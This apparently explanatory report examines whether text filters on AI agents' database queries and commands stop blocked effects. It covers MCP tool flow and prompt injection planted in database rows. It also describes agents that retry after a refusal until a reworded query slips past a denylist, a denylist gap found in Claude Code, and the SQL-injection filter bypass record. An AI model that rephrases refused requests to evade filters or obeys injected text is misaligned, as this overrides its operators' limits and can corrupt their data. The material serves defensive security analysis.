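# Text filters on AI agents' database queries and commands: do they stop an agent that pursues a blocked effect?

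## How an agent's query reaches a database and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a request, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result as text before writing the next request. Many agents have a tool that queries a database or runs commands on a computer, and the people who build these tools often want to allow less than the database or operating system would. They commonly use a syntactic filter, which accepts or refuses a query or command based on its text, without working out what it will do. Some filters use a denylist, which refuses anything that matches a list of forbidden words or patterns and accepts everything else. Others use an allowlist, which accepts only the forms it names.

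People who filter the wording of requests usually want to prevent a change to the data or a disclosure of it. This change or disclosure is the blocked effect. For example, someone who forbids the word DELETE wants to keep the rows. A bypass is a request that passes the filter and still produces the blocked effect. Programmers put such filters in front of websites' databases long before AI agents existed, but an agent writes fluent SQL, receives each refusal and can try again within seconds. The question is whether a filter still prevents the blocked effect when an agent keeps trying to produce it.

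Programs use SQL to work with most relational databases, which keep data in tables of rows and columns. A SELECT statement reads rows, INSERT adds them, UPDATE changes them and DELETE removes them. For example, a company might keep its sales in a table named `orders` and give its managers a reporting agent that answers questions about those sales. The agent is allowed to read the table, and the blocked effect is any change to its rows.

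### From tool call to result

Suppose a manager asks an agent how many of last week's orders went out late. The agent's model has no connection to the database and can only produce a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments. In many products, the message follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside programs. The program that offers the tools is called an MCP server, and the application that runs the model is its client.

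The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments itself, although the specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. One of its examples is a tool named `execute_sql` with two arguments, a region and a query. The tool's definition requires only that the query be a string, so any SQL fits the declared format. The specification requires servers to validate their inputs and have proper access controls, but it leaves the server's developer to decide what SQL is valid for a given agent.

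Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reproduces the central code of one such server, Anthropic's now-archived reference server for PostgreSQL. The code extracts the string from the tool call, takes a connection from a pool of open connections, and starts a read-only transaction, in which PostgreSQL rejects writes. It then sends the string to the database without checking it, converts the resulting rows to text for the model, and returns the connection to the pool. A developer who wants a syntactic filter would place it after the server extracts the string and before it sends the string to the database.

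The MCP server sends the string through a driver, a library that implements the database's network protocol. According to PostgreSQL's *Message Flow*, the driver first sends a start-up message that names a database and a user, and after login it sends each query as a text string. The user is the account whose credentials the MCP server holds, and the message identifies neither the manager nor the model. An ordinary query message can contain several statements separated by semicolons, but a message that sets up a prepared statement can contain only one. One tool call can therefore run several statements unless the server's developer has chosen the prepared-statement message.

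Inside the database, a lexer splits the query string into tokens (keywords, names, quoted values). A parser then uses SQL's grammar to arrange the tokens into a syntax tree, which shows the statements, tables and function calls in the query. According to Crunchy Data's *The Parser Stage*, a copy of a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, PostgreSQL builds this tree using only fixed syntax rules, without looking anything up. The tree records the name `orders`, for example, but not whether it refers to a table or to anything that exists. PostgreSQL then consults the system catalogs, which list the database's contents, to determine which tables, functions and operators the query refers to.

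Two more stages come before anything runs. A rewriter applies stored rules. For example, PostgreSQL's *The Path of a Query* explains that the rewriter replaces a view, which is a saved query that looks like a table, with the tables underneath it. A planner then compares ways of getting the same result and picks the one it estimates will run fastest.

Only at this point does the database compare the query with the account's rights. PGXN's *Permissions* explains that the analysis stage only records what needs checking and leaves enforcement to the executor, the component that runs the plan. In PostgreSQL's source code, the routine that prepares a plan for execution checks permissions first, before it opens a table. By then the database has resolved the names and expanded the views, so the check uses a list of actual tables and the actions the plan will perform on them, and no longer depends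 on the query's original wording. If the check succeeds, the executor fetches or changes the rows, and the result travels back through the driver, server and client to the model.

### Four checks on one request

The path offers several places to intervene, and four kinds of check come up again and again in tools for agents.

A keyword or pattern denylist searches the raw string for forbidden words. A first-word check accepts the string only if it begins with a permitted word, usually SELECT. Node.js Security describes a published MCP server whose read-only mode relied on this check, which proved inadequate. A syntax-tree check parses the query with the filter's own parser and inspects the tree, for instance to confirm that it holds a single SELECT statement. All three checks run before the query reaches the database.

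The database performs the fourth check. A role is a database account, and a privilege lets a role perform a particular action on a given object. According to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, only the owner of a new table and the superusers can do anything with it at first. Every other role needs a grant, and reading, inserting, updating, deleting and emptying a table are separate privileges. A grant takes one line, as in the example in Crunchy Data's *Privileges* that gives the role `joe` the right to update a table of accounts. For the reporting agent, an administrator would create a role, here `reporter`, and grant it only SELECT on `orders`.

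Suppose the agent now sends a request to change a row, openly written:

`UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE order_id = 1042;`

| Check | What it works on | What it tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword denylist | The characters of the string | Does a forbidden word occur anywhere? | Refused: the string contains UPDATE |
| First-word check | The start of the string | Is the opening word a permitted one? | Refused: the string does not open with SELECT |
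| Syntax-tree check | A tree from the filter's own parser | Are all the statements of a permitted type? | Refused: the tree holds an UPDATE statement with `orders` as its target |
| Database privilege | The tables and actions in the database's plan | Does this role hold the privilege each action needs? | Refused: `reporter` has no UPDATE privilege on `orders` |

All four checks handle this request equally well, so a developer who tests a new filter with a few similar statements will find no reason to prefer one. They give different results on other requests, including harmless ones. For example, a manager might ask how many orders have a customer note containing the word "update". The natural query is a SELECT with "update" as a quoted search term. A simple denylist refuses it because it contains a forbidden word. The other three checks allow it because, respectively, it starts with SELECT,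 a parser treats the quoted word as a value rather than a command, and the role may read the table.

That error leaves the manager without an answer but does not harm the rows. The opposite error, allowing a harmful query, is more serious. It can happen because a query's text does not always determine its effect, for example when the query calls code stored in the database by name. Tree checks can also fail because the filter's parser is usually a different program from the database's parser, and the two may parse the same string differently.

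The privilege check has a different weakness because it depends entirely on which role the MCP server uses. If the server logs in as the owner of `orders`, the first three checks still refuse the plain UPDATE, but the database itself would allow it. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a security bulletin about its PostgreSQL server for agents, warns against connecting as a superuser or the cluster's master user. It calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges the strongest control, because the database then enforces the boundary "regardless of what SQL reaches it", and treats the server's blocklist as an additional layer.

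The bulletin's advice also suggests why text filters persist. The developer of an MCP server ships the filter, but the person who installs the server supplies the login. Because some users log in with an administrator's password, the developer can't promise everyone a read-only mode through database privileges alone. The developer can, however, add a list of forbidden words in a few lines of code, without cooperation from whoever runs the database.

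### Where harmful queries come from

Recent systems still rely on such lists. AgentNLQ turns questions in ordinary language into SQL and runs it through an MCP server. Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues (2026), who built it at the bank JPMorganChase, report in *AGENTNLQ* that it answered 78.1% of the questions correctly on BIRD, a standard test of this skill. Its guardrails block nine types of statement: insert, update, delete, merge, create, alter, drop, truncate and replace. This is a denylist, since any other type passes. The paper does not specify whether the guardrails find these statements by searching the text or by inspecting a syntax tree, though the system already uses a parser, the open-source library SQLGlot, to validate the syntax of each candidate query. The published evaluation covers accuracy and speed but not the guardrails.

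Bogdanov and colleagues justify the guardrail as a precaution for "the unlikely scenario" that the generator writes a data-changing statement. That scenario is a mistake by the model, but harmful queries can arise in other ways. A filter that reliably catches mistakes can be useless against those other queries, so a claim that it withstands harmful queries means little without specifying which kinds.

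An agent can write a harmful statement by mistake, without trying to get past the filter. The model misreads the request, or takes a test database for the live one, and writes the wrong statement in the same way it would write any other. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant with full use of a command line, which might inadvertently delete many files even without an attack. To stop mistakes, a filter has to recognise the harmful statements that models write by habit. A fair measure of the filter is the share of these statements it stops. A denylist may well stop a large share, because statements written by habit look like the UPDATE above.

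In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them. In the running example, a customer could type a sentence into the delivery-note field telling any AI system that reads it to mark the order as paid. When the manager asks for a summary of the week's notes, the agent reads the rows, and the sentence enters the model's context along with the manager's request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore consider any database whose contents others can modify an insecure source, and they caution that block and allow lists "might be incomplete or outdated". The attacker can choose the exact SQL in advance and, if the MCP server is open source, test it on a private copy of the filter. The attacker needs only one wording that gets through and produces the effect, so the filter withstands injection only if it stops every wording that would produce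 the effect, however well it does on typical statements.

The remaining source is a model that looks for another route after a refusal, which can happen without an adversary. For example, a manager asks the agent to fix an order with the wrong status, the filter refuses the UPDATE, and the model tries another way to finish the task. The Model Context Protocol makes this easy because it places failed input validation among the errors that contain feedback for the model to "self-correct and retry", and recommends that clients pass these errors on. This is the right design for a date in the wrong format, but after a refused UPDATE, the feedback shows the model that this wording failed and encourages it to try another. The protocol also has no session that links one call to the next, so the server will check the second request without reference to the first unless its developer has built in a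 record of refusals.

After each failed query, AgentNLQ condenses the history into a single message for the next attempt, containing the original question, every earlier attempt and its outcome, the latest error, and an instruction not to repeat failed strategies. The retries are meant to improve accuracy, and the questions it receives call for reading data, so the agent should seldom have reason to pursue a refused write. But if the guardrail's refusals enter that history like any other failure, the next prompt is in effect an instruction to find another way to do what was refused.

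A filter stops a model that retries only if no request in the whole series produces the blocked effect, over as many attempts as the agent has. If each new wording independently had a chance *p* of bypassing the filter, the chance of at least one bypass in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2%, that is about 8% for four attempts, which is AgentNLQ's cap, and about 64% for fifty. Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance can be lower or higher. A model that rephrases the same idea gains little from a long series, while one that learns from the refusals gains more than the formula suggests.

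Prompt injection and retrying can also combine. Hidden text may give the agent only a goal, such as changing a payment status, and leave it to try different queries until one passes the filter. The attacker then doesn't need to know anything about the filter.

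## Theory: when the text of a query settles its effect

A syntactic filter can work only if the wording of a request determines its effect. Wording always determines effect in some languages and can't in others, and SQL contains parts of both kinds.

### What it means to block an operation

In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) define the problem for shell commands, the typed instructions that start programs on a computer. Their definitions carry over to SQL with little change. A request is a command *c* with arguments *a*. A deny-rule *r* is a test on the request whose result, *r*(*c*, *a*), is yes or no. A denylist *L* is a set of deny-rules, and it blocks a request if at least one rule returns yes. The rules test only the command and its arguments as written, which Chen and Lin call the "surface form".

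An operation describes the result instead. Let *S* be the set of states that some part of the system can be in, such as all possible contents of a disk. An operation *o* is a function from *S* to *S*, and a request performs *o* if running it in state *s* leaves the system in state *o*(*s*). Two commands that work differently perform the same operation if they leave the same state behind. Chen and Lin count printed output as part of the state, so disclosures are operations too. For a database, the state must likewise include the reply to the agent. Otherwise a SELECT that reveals every customer's address would change nothing and so perform no operation worth blocking.

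Two definitions then connect the list with the result:

- *L* fully blocks *o* if it blocks at least one request that performs *o* and lets none through.
- *L* incompletely blocks *o* if it blocks at least one request that performs *o* but lets another through.

A bypass is a request that gets past the filter and produces the blocked effect. Chen and Lin point out that a bypass can be an ordinary use of a command, so it need not exploit a fault in the software. Their argument holds even if the filter matches its patterns perfectly.

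An operation that the list doesn't restrict at all falls under neither definition, because Chen and Lin assume that the list's author left it unrestricted on purpose. They infer what the author wanted to prevent from what the list already stops, since the alternative would be to interview thousands of authors. This inference is reasonable but can be wrong, because many commands perform several operations, and a rule meant to stop one operation can look like an incomplete attempt to stop another.

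A filter fully blocks an effect on a particular machine only if no request that the machine can run gets past the filter and causes the effect. No number of successful tests can prove this, because a single untested bypass would make it false. It can also stop being true without anyone editing the filter's list, because a newly installed program or database extension adds requests that its author never considered.

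### A language with three verbs

If a query language is small enough, it is easy to prove that a filter fully blocks an effect. For example, a store of numbered boxes that hold text might have a language with three verbs. `show 4` displays the contents of box 4, `set 4 hello` puts "hello" in it, and `clear 4` empties it. Every request consists of one verb and its arguments. The filter is meant to block any change to a box's contents.

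A denylist with one rule against `set` and one against `clear` fully blocks this effect, because every request starts with `set`, `clear` or a third verb that only displays text.

Suppose the language gains a fourth verb, `run`, which carries out the text in a box as a request. Then `run 4` displays box 1 if box 4 holds `show 1`, but empties box 1 if box 4 holds `clear 1`. The old denylist accepts `run 4` in either case, so it no longer fully blocks the effect.

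A more sophisticated analysis of the request can't fix this. The string `run 4` is identical in both cases, so a filter that uses only the string must either accept both requests and let a change through, or refuse both and block a harmless one. The filter's author can restore full blocking by adding a rule against `run`, which also blocks its harmless uses, but only if the author knows that `run` exists and what it does.

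Chen and Lin found a gap of this kind in a denylist built into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The list is meant to cover commands that can execute arbitrary code, which go to a language model for review even if the user's own allowlist permits them. It named interpreters, package managers and shells but omitted a standard text-processing utility that can also run code passed to it. The false assumption was that the list included every program able to run code. Adding the utility fixes only that omission. Chen and Lin reported the gap to Anthropic and suggest combining such lists with other controls, such as a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach regardless of the command that started it.

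### How SQL outgrows the three verbs

Even without anything like `run`, SQL offers several ways to the same effect. A filter meant to protect the rows of `orders` has to cover DELETE, TRUNCATE (which empties a table), DROP (which removes the table itself), and any other way the database's dialect provides. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes the same burden for a rule that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. Some ways of sending are obvious, but others may lie "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and whoever writes the rule has to include them all in the definition of sending. This is laborious but possible when the list of features is fixed.

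Stored procedures and functions are a harder problem because they work like `run`. The calling query contains only a name, and the code behind that name may change rows even when the query is a SELECT. A syntax tree shows the call but not what the code does. If an administrator changes what the code does, the same query will have a different effect.

When a function uses dynamic SQL, a filter can't find the statement even by looking up the function's code. The function can assemble the statement from several pieces, some of them taken from tables, and then run it, so the finished statement doesn't exist until after the filter has made its decision.

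### When the filter and the database read different queries

A filter can also fail on a query that contains no stored code, because the filter and the database may parse the query differently, and the database may then run something the filter did not approve. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) treats this as a general weakness of systems built from several components. Each component decodes messages with its own program, and an attacker can look for a message that two of them decode differently.

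One cause is that the filter is too simple for the language. Many denylists use regular expressions, which in their strict form correspond to finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep track of unlimited nesting, such as parentheses within parentheses. Some earlier SQL validators used finite automata anyway, and the developers of one argued that the loss of precision did no harm in practice. Sassaman and colleagues found four places in PostgreSQL's grammar that allow this kind of nesting. One of them allows a complete data-changing statement inside a larger statement.

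A full parser avoids that problem but may still use a different SQL dialect from the database's. Sassaman and colleagues list several validators that parsed standard SQL, or a variant of it, in front of databases that used other grammars. Most programming languages have roughly context-free grammars, and no general procedure can decide whether two such grammars accept the same strings. A procedure does exist for the deterministic grammars that PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite use, but none of the validators' developers had offered a proof that their grammar matched the database's. Even with that proof, a validator could parse a query differently from the database, because two grammars can accept the same strings and build different trees from them.

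Character encoding caused a mismatch between validators and PostgreSQL in 2006. A validator might treat each byte as one character while the server used an encoding in which a character could take several bytes. The server could then end a quoted value at a different point than the validator did, and treat as SQL some text that the validator had treated as data. Sassaman and colleagues recommend building the filter from the database's own lexer and grammar, as a 2005 tool named Dejector did. Such a filter depends on one revision of the database's parser and must be updated when the parser changes. It also needs to use the same encoding as the server, or the mismatch can return.

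### A question that a parser can answer exactly

Some security questions depend only on a query's structure, and a check on its text can be exactly right for these. Su and Wassermann identified one in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (2006), for websites that build queries by joining the programmer's fixed text with a visitor's input. They define a query as an injection attack if it is grammatical but some piece of input does not fill exactly one permitted node of the query's syntax tree.

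Suppose a page looks up an order by its number. The programmer writes the query up to the equals sign, and the visitor supplies `1042`, which becomes a single number in the parse tree. If the visitor instead enters a number followed by an extra condition, the input spreads over several branches, and no permitted node contains exactly that text.

Su and Wassermann's algorithm puts markers around each input and extends the SQL grammar so that the markers may enclose only permitted kinds of node, such as a number or a name. It rejects any marked query that fails to parse. They prove that the algorithm accepts a query exactly when it is grammatical and not an injection attack. On the PHP versions of five web applications, their tool stopped all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests. However, the attacks came from an existing collection and were not designed to defeat this tool.

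The result is exact because Su and Wassermann define what the query should do by the programmer's fixed text. If the programmer mistakenly writes a query that drops a needed table, the algorithm will let it pass. When an agent writes the entire query, there is no fixed text to protect. The definition can then only restrict which types of statement the agent may write, as a syntax-tree check already does. It does not cover the effects of a permitted statement that calls stored code. A developer can recover the original guarantee by writing the query in advance and letting the agent fill in only the values, but the agent can then answer only the questions that the developer anticipated.

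### Why no check can classify every program

A more thorough filter might inspect the database as well as the query, follow every call into stored code and work out which statements would run. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) analyses such checks, which must accept or reject a program in finite time before it runs. A check like this can enforce a policy exactly only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some procedure can always finish and correctly determine whether a program complies. A rule that a program must never perform a certain action is not decidable if programs can express any computation.

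No filter can correctly classify every request as harmful or harmless. For any program *M*, one can write a request that runs *M* without touching the data and deletes the rows of `orders` if *M* finishes. This request is harmless exactly when *M* runs forever, so a filter that classified every request correctly would also determine, for every program, whether it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

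Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a short program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026. If the program is unsafe, running it for long enough will prove it, but running it without incident for any length of time won't prove it safe.

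The theorem doesn't apply to a plain SELECT over finite tables, with no recursion and no stored code. Such a query always finishes, and an author can work out what it does. The theorem does apply to the procedural languages inside many databases, which have loops and conditions. A time limit makes the question decidable again, since the checker can run the program on a copy of the database until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs. One such program runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so an early verdict is wrong. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), which applies related results to rules about language models' outputs, advises anyone who writes an undecidable policy to expect errors from whatever enforces it.

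Checking a program's actions as it runs avoids the need to predict them. Schneider studied execution monitors, which watch a program's steps and stop it just before a forbidden one. They can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens" where any violation becomes visible after finitely many steps. Access control is one example. A database can check privileges when a stored procedure tries to delete rows, so it doesn't need to predict whether the procedure will do so. This works only if the monitor checks every relevant step and the program can't alter the monitor.

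Schneider's result also limits what monitors can do about disclosure. A monitor can stop a role from reading a table, but it can't exactly enforce a rule about what someone may infer from permitted answers, because what someone can infer depends on what the answers would have been if the data were different. Hamlen and colleagues later corrected Schneider's account by showing that some policies meet his conditions but can't be enforced by any monitor.

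### Refusing whatever the check cannot classify

Undecidability rules out a filter that is right about every program, but a filter can still be safe if it refuses some harmless ones. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of requiring that programs eventually finish, which is undecidable. A check that accepts only programs that finish within 100 steps never accepts one that breaks this policy, although it rejects good programs that take longer.

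Pérez-Acle states the requirement using three sets of programs. *O* contains the programs the gatekeeper must admit, *P* contains all the harmless ones, and *A* contains those it does admit. The gatekeeper needs *O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P* and a reliable test for membership in *A*. For the reporting agent, *O* would be the queries that managers need answered. A suitable *A* is easy to describe if those are all plain SELECTs on `orders`, but none exists if *O* includes every harmless program in a full programming language.

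Such refusals can block many safe programs. In small finite models of programs, Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule that rejected any model containing the forbidden action, even if execution could never reach it. The rule never admitted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the models grew from three states to five. An exact check was possible in these models, so the rule rejected safe ones because it was crude, not because the problem was undecidable.

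For SQL, a syntactic filter is sound, meaning that it never accepts a query that produces the blocked effect, if it meets four conditions:

- It accepts a closed set of forms, and its author has examined every kind of statement, clause, function and operator in that set.
- It uses the database's own parser, in the same version and with the same settings.
- Accepted queries run no opaque code. The author has examined any stored code that they can reach, including code behind views and operators, and nobody can replace it unnoticed.
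- It refuses everything else, including text that it can't parse.

If a filter that meets these conditions accepts a query, the query contains only forms on the list, because the filter refuses everything else by default. The database builds the same tree as the filter, so it runs only those forms. The filter's author has examined them, along with any code they call, and found that none can produce the blocked effect.

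A denylist allows anything it does not list. In the three-verb language this makes no difference, because forbidding two verbs is the same as permitting only the third. It matters in a language that keeps growing, because a denylist lets through features its author has never heard of, and any of them could be a bypass. An allowlist blocks those features by default.

If a read-only filter is sound, no query it accepts can change the data, so an agent can't change the data by retrying. When a filter allows some writes, however, one request may alter data or code that a later request uses. Disclosures can also accumulate, for example when several permitted totals together reveal what one customer spent. In both cases, the filter's author has to consider whole series of requests rather than each request separately.

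### From worst cases to working agents

The impossibility theorems show that every filter of a certain kind has an exception, but not how common the exceptions are or whether an agent would find one. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and tested each by running it for a limited number of steps. With 8 steps, the test caught every unsafe program of length 4 but missed 30.2% of those of length 24. With 128 steps or more, it missed none at any length tested.

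Pérez-Acle wrote programs that were each designed to defeat a particular checker, covering eight checkers and using eight different time limits. Only the checker that ran the program for the whole time limit was right. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that searched the code for the name of the forbidden operation.

An agent that tries again after a refusal writes familiar commands, unlike the random programs and the purpose-built ones. It doesn't need to encode an unsolved mathematical problem to get past a filter. Chen and Lin found bypasses in most of the denylists they tested, and these were existing commands missing from the lists. Undecidability therefore explains little about how ordinary denylists fail, and it is not an argument against a narrow filter that accepts a few well-understood forms.

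An agent's reaction to refusals also makes a filter's performance hard to predict from past queries. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) extends Schneider's analysis to gates that allow or block an agent's tool calls, and shows that once blocking changes what the agent proposes next, error rates measured without the gate need not predict how well it will work in use. For example, a filter might stop 99% of the harmful queries in old logs from agents that had never been refused. That rate could be accurate for an agent's first attempt but a poor guide to its fifth, so a developer has to test the agent with the filter on to measure how well it handles later attempts.

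## The record of SQL injection filters before AI agents

Programmers had about two decades of experience with text filters before AI agents began to write SQL, mostly from defending against SQL injection. In this attack, a website visitor enters SQL where the site expects data, such as a name, and the site's code pastes it into a query. In the early 2000s, companies began to put web application firewalls in front of their sites to catch such input. These firewalls split each request into fields, such as form values and cookies, and block the request if a field matches a rule.

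Many of these firewalls use the Core Rule Set (CRS), an open-source denylist made up largely of regular expressions. Volunteers maintain it as a project of OWASP, a software security non-profit. MITRE, which runs a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that denylists often cover only the best-known bad inputs. Five classes of filter failure recur in the published record of SQL injection: encodings, comments and spacing, dialect features, stored procedures, and dynamic SQL.

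### Encodings and character sets

A computer can represent one character in several ways, for example as a number or as different bytes in different character sets. *A Classification of SQL Injection Attacks and Countermeasures* (Halfond, Viegas and Orso, 2006) reviewed the known kinds of attack and the research tools built to stop them. Developers of common scanners had assumed that a dangerous character would always be represented the same way, so the scanners searched for characters such as quotation marks but did not decode every representation that the database would accept.

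Nine of the tools detected attacks mostly while the website was running. Halfond and colleagues judged that only three of these stopped every attack that used an alternative encoding. All three did so by using the database's lexer or parser to interpret the query. The researchers judged most of the tools by their published designs because they had no working copies to test. Two of the researchers had also built one of the three successful tools.

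A more recent flaw was in a CRS rule that checks which character sets a multipart request declares. Each part of such a request can declare its own. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-21876* (2026), the rule went through all the parts but overwrote the stored value each time, so the next step checked only the last one. A forbidden character set in an earlier part could therefore pass. The rule's developers had assumed that the next step would receive every value. The flaw had existed since they introduced the rule. OWASP CRS's *CVE-2026-21876 critical multipart charset bypass fixed in CRS 4.22.0 and 3.3.8* (2026) gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Versions 4.22.0 and 3.3.8 fixed it.

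Database developers make mistakes with encodings too. PostgreSQL has functions that quote a value so that the database treats it as data. *CVE-2025-1094* reports that these functions could miss quotation syntax in text that was invalid in its declared encoding. The flaw mattered only in certain uses, mainly when an application passed the result to PostgreSQL's command-line program. PostgreSQL fixed it in version 17.3 and in updates to older versions.

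### Comments and spacing

SQL lets programmers put comments in a query and separate words with several kinds of blank character. In 2011, the team behind ModSecurity, a program that applies the CRS rules, invited the public to extract data from four demonstration websites without triggering the rules. LevelBlue's *ModSecurity SQL Injection Challenge* reports more than 650 participants, counted by internet address, and describes nine successful bypasses, six of which used comments or unusual spacing.

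In one of the six, a CRS rule removed comments from the input and then searched the remaining text for a suspicious pair of keywords. The removal step placed the end of a comment differently from the MySQL database, so it deleted text that MySQL then ran. The rule's developers had assumed that cleaning the input could only make an attack easier to find. They changed some rules to search after every cleaning step as well as at the end, and added others that treat a comment marker as suspicious in itself.

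That change blocked another contestant's method before he had succeeded with it, but he found a new one that got past a rule matching a forbidden word only when the word stood alone. The authors had added that restriction to reduce false alarms. After a later bypass, they concluded that regular expressions could not capture all the possible logic of SQL queries and added a cruder rule that flags any input with four or more special characters.

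The other three bypasses exploited gaps in what the filter inspected. One contestant placed SQL in a cookie that no rule checked. Another used the way some websites join repeated fields. CRS already had rules for this, but the organisers had not switched them on. The third split the SQL between two fields, neither of which looked suspicious alone.

### Dialect features the filter did not know

*{JS-ON*, published by the security company Claroty in 2022, describes an SQL injection flaw that the company's researchers found in a product for managing wireless networks. Their attack worked on a copy they had installed themselves, but Amazon's firewall blocked it on the cloud version. To learn what the firewall blocked, they built a deliberately vulnerable website, put it behind the same firewall and sent hundreds of requests. They concluded that firewalls look for known SQL words, try to parse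 the input as SQL, or do both. Each approach fails on SQL syntax that the firewall doesn't recognise.

The researchers found such syntax in JSON, a text format for structured data. Databases began accepting JSON expressions inside SQL as early as 2012, and by 2022 all the major ones did so by default. Attacks containing JSON expressions got past firewalls from Palo Alto Networks, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, F5 and Imperva, but Check Point's firewall already protected against them. The five vendors had in effect assumed that their description of SQL was still complete.

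PortSwigger's *Five vendors act to thwart generic hack* reports that all five vendors have since added JSON to their SQL checks. The OWASP CRS project followed with its own rule, described in *A new rule to prevent SQL in JSON* (2023). These fixes cover only JSON, so the vendors will have to update their filters again when databases add other syntax.

### Stored procedures

Database vendors ship their products with standard stored procedures, some of which can interact with the operating system. Most of the tools that Halfond and colleagues reviewed checked only the queries that a website's own code produced, on the assumption that no other SQL would run. The reviewers judged that seven of the nine runtime tools could not stop attacks through stored procedures, and that the other two could stop them only partially. The seven included all three tools that had handled encodings well, among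 them the one by Su and Wassermann. Using the database's parser had not helped, because these tools parsed the website's query and not the SQL that the procedure ran.

Stored procedures can also weaken a database's access controls. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* gives an example from Microsoft's SQL Server, whose main default roles are for reading, writing and owning a database. Before stored procedures came into use, administrators gave a website the reading or writing role. Neither role lets an account run stored procedures, so some organisations that used only the default roles had to run their websites as the owner. An attacker who broke in then had full rights to a database that they might otherwise have been able only to read.

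The fix is to limit what a database account can call. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) repeats OWASP's advice to disable stored procedures and command execution where they aren't needed. If a website needs stored procedures and never writes its own queries, OWASP recommends letting its account run only the procedures it needs and giving it no direct rights to the tables.

### Dynamic SQL

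Many developers believed that putting a website's queries in stored procedures made it safe from injection, because they wrongly assumed that only the statement sent by the website mattered. Halfond and colleagues describe a login procedure that receives a name, a password and a PIN, joins them into the text of a query and runs it. The website's call to the procedure always has the same harmless form, and the injection happens inside the database.

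OWASP's fix is to write the procedure so that it treats its inputs only as values. If a developer can't avoid assembling SQL inside a procedure, OWASP requires the inputs to be validated or escaped. It also tells auditors to search procedures for the commands that run assembled text.

Harmful text can also stay in a table until another query uses it. In a classic case, someone registers on a website under a name that contains SQL. The site stores the name correctly, as data. When the user later changes their password, the site's code pastes the stored name into an UPDATE statement, which changes the administrator's password instead. The developer assumed that a value that was safe to store would be safe for every later use. Halfond and colleagues note that a filter on the network between visitors and the website can't inspect this text when it does harm, because by then it comes from the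 database. Developers can prevent the attack by treating stored values as untrusted each time they put them into a query.

### Errors in reading the surrounding request

A web firewall must find the SQL in a request before checking it, and it can fail to do so even if its SQL rules are all sound. Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *WAFFLED* by altering only the request around the attack text. They first confirmed that the firewalls' standard rules blocked the attacks in unaltered requests. They then generated 373,670 altered requests in three common formats (multipart, XML and JSON) and sent them through five firewalls with default settings to websites built with popular frameworks.

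A request counted as a bypass only if it passed the firewall and the framework then recovered the attack text. Without the second requirement, more than half of the altered requests could have counted as bypasses, because many firewalls let through malformed requests that no website could use. The authors also reduced each bypass to the fewest changes that still worked and discarded duplicates.

The researchers were left with 1,207 firewall bypasses in 24 classes: 557 in JSON, 351 in multipart requests and 299 in XML. They counted each combination of firewall and framework separately, so there were fewer underlying faults. Cloudflare, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud Armor and ModSecurity all let some attacks through. Amazon's firewall let none through, which suggests that the failures were avoidable.

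Google classed the report as a high-priority vulnerability and paid a reward. Cloudflare said it was working on a fix. ModSecurity and Microsoft acknowledged the bypasses, and Microsoft was already replacing the affected rules with a newer set that addressed them.

Akhavani and colleagues also built a program that screens multipart requests before they reach the firewall. It parses each request by the strict published grammar, rejects any that don't conform, and rewrites the rest in a standard form. When tested on 63 of the bypasses, it rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, all of which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. It also accepted every valid message in a set taken from other projects' tests.

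### The case for imperfect filters

Maintainers of these filters generally make modest claims for them. In OWASP CRS's *What we learnt from our bug bounty program* (2023), the project's co-lead writes that a firewall is an additional layer of defense and that the team does not expect it to stop a dedicated attacker. They argue that a filter stops bulk attacks and slows down the rest.

Claroty's research supports the claim about bulk attacks. Its researchers found that most modern firewalls still easily identified sqlmap, a popular open-source program that automates SQL injection, even though sqlmap includes some techniques for evading firewalls. But this protection can be short-lived, because a bypass that takes an expert weeks to discover can soon be added to sqlmap, where people with little skill can use it. Claroty's researchers published an extension that added their JSON technique to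 sqlmap, and sqlmap's own developers had already added a comment technique from the 2011 challenge.

Successful contestants in the 2011 challenge needed an average of 433 requests and 72 hours to find a bypass. The minimums were 118 requests and 10 hours. TaoSecurity's *SQL Injection Challenge and Time-Based Security* (2011) treats the 10 hours as the time a security team has to notice an attack and close the hole. These figures exclude most of the 650 participants, who found no bypass, although nobody recorded how hard they tried.

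A filter's apparent strength also depends on who tests it. The CRS project's first bug bounty, which offered rewards for bypasses, produced no reports because the usual bounty hunters had no interest in studying the rules. In spring 2022, the organisers tried again and invited specialists who had published firewall bypasses. These specialists sent 175 reports in three weeks, and the maintainers extracted 511 separate attacks from them. Almost a dozen findings could disable part of the rule set.

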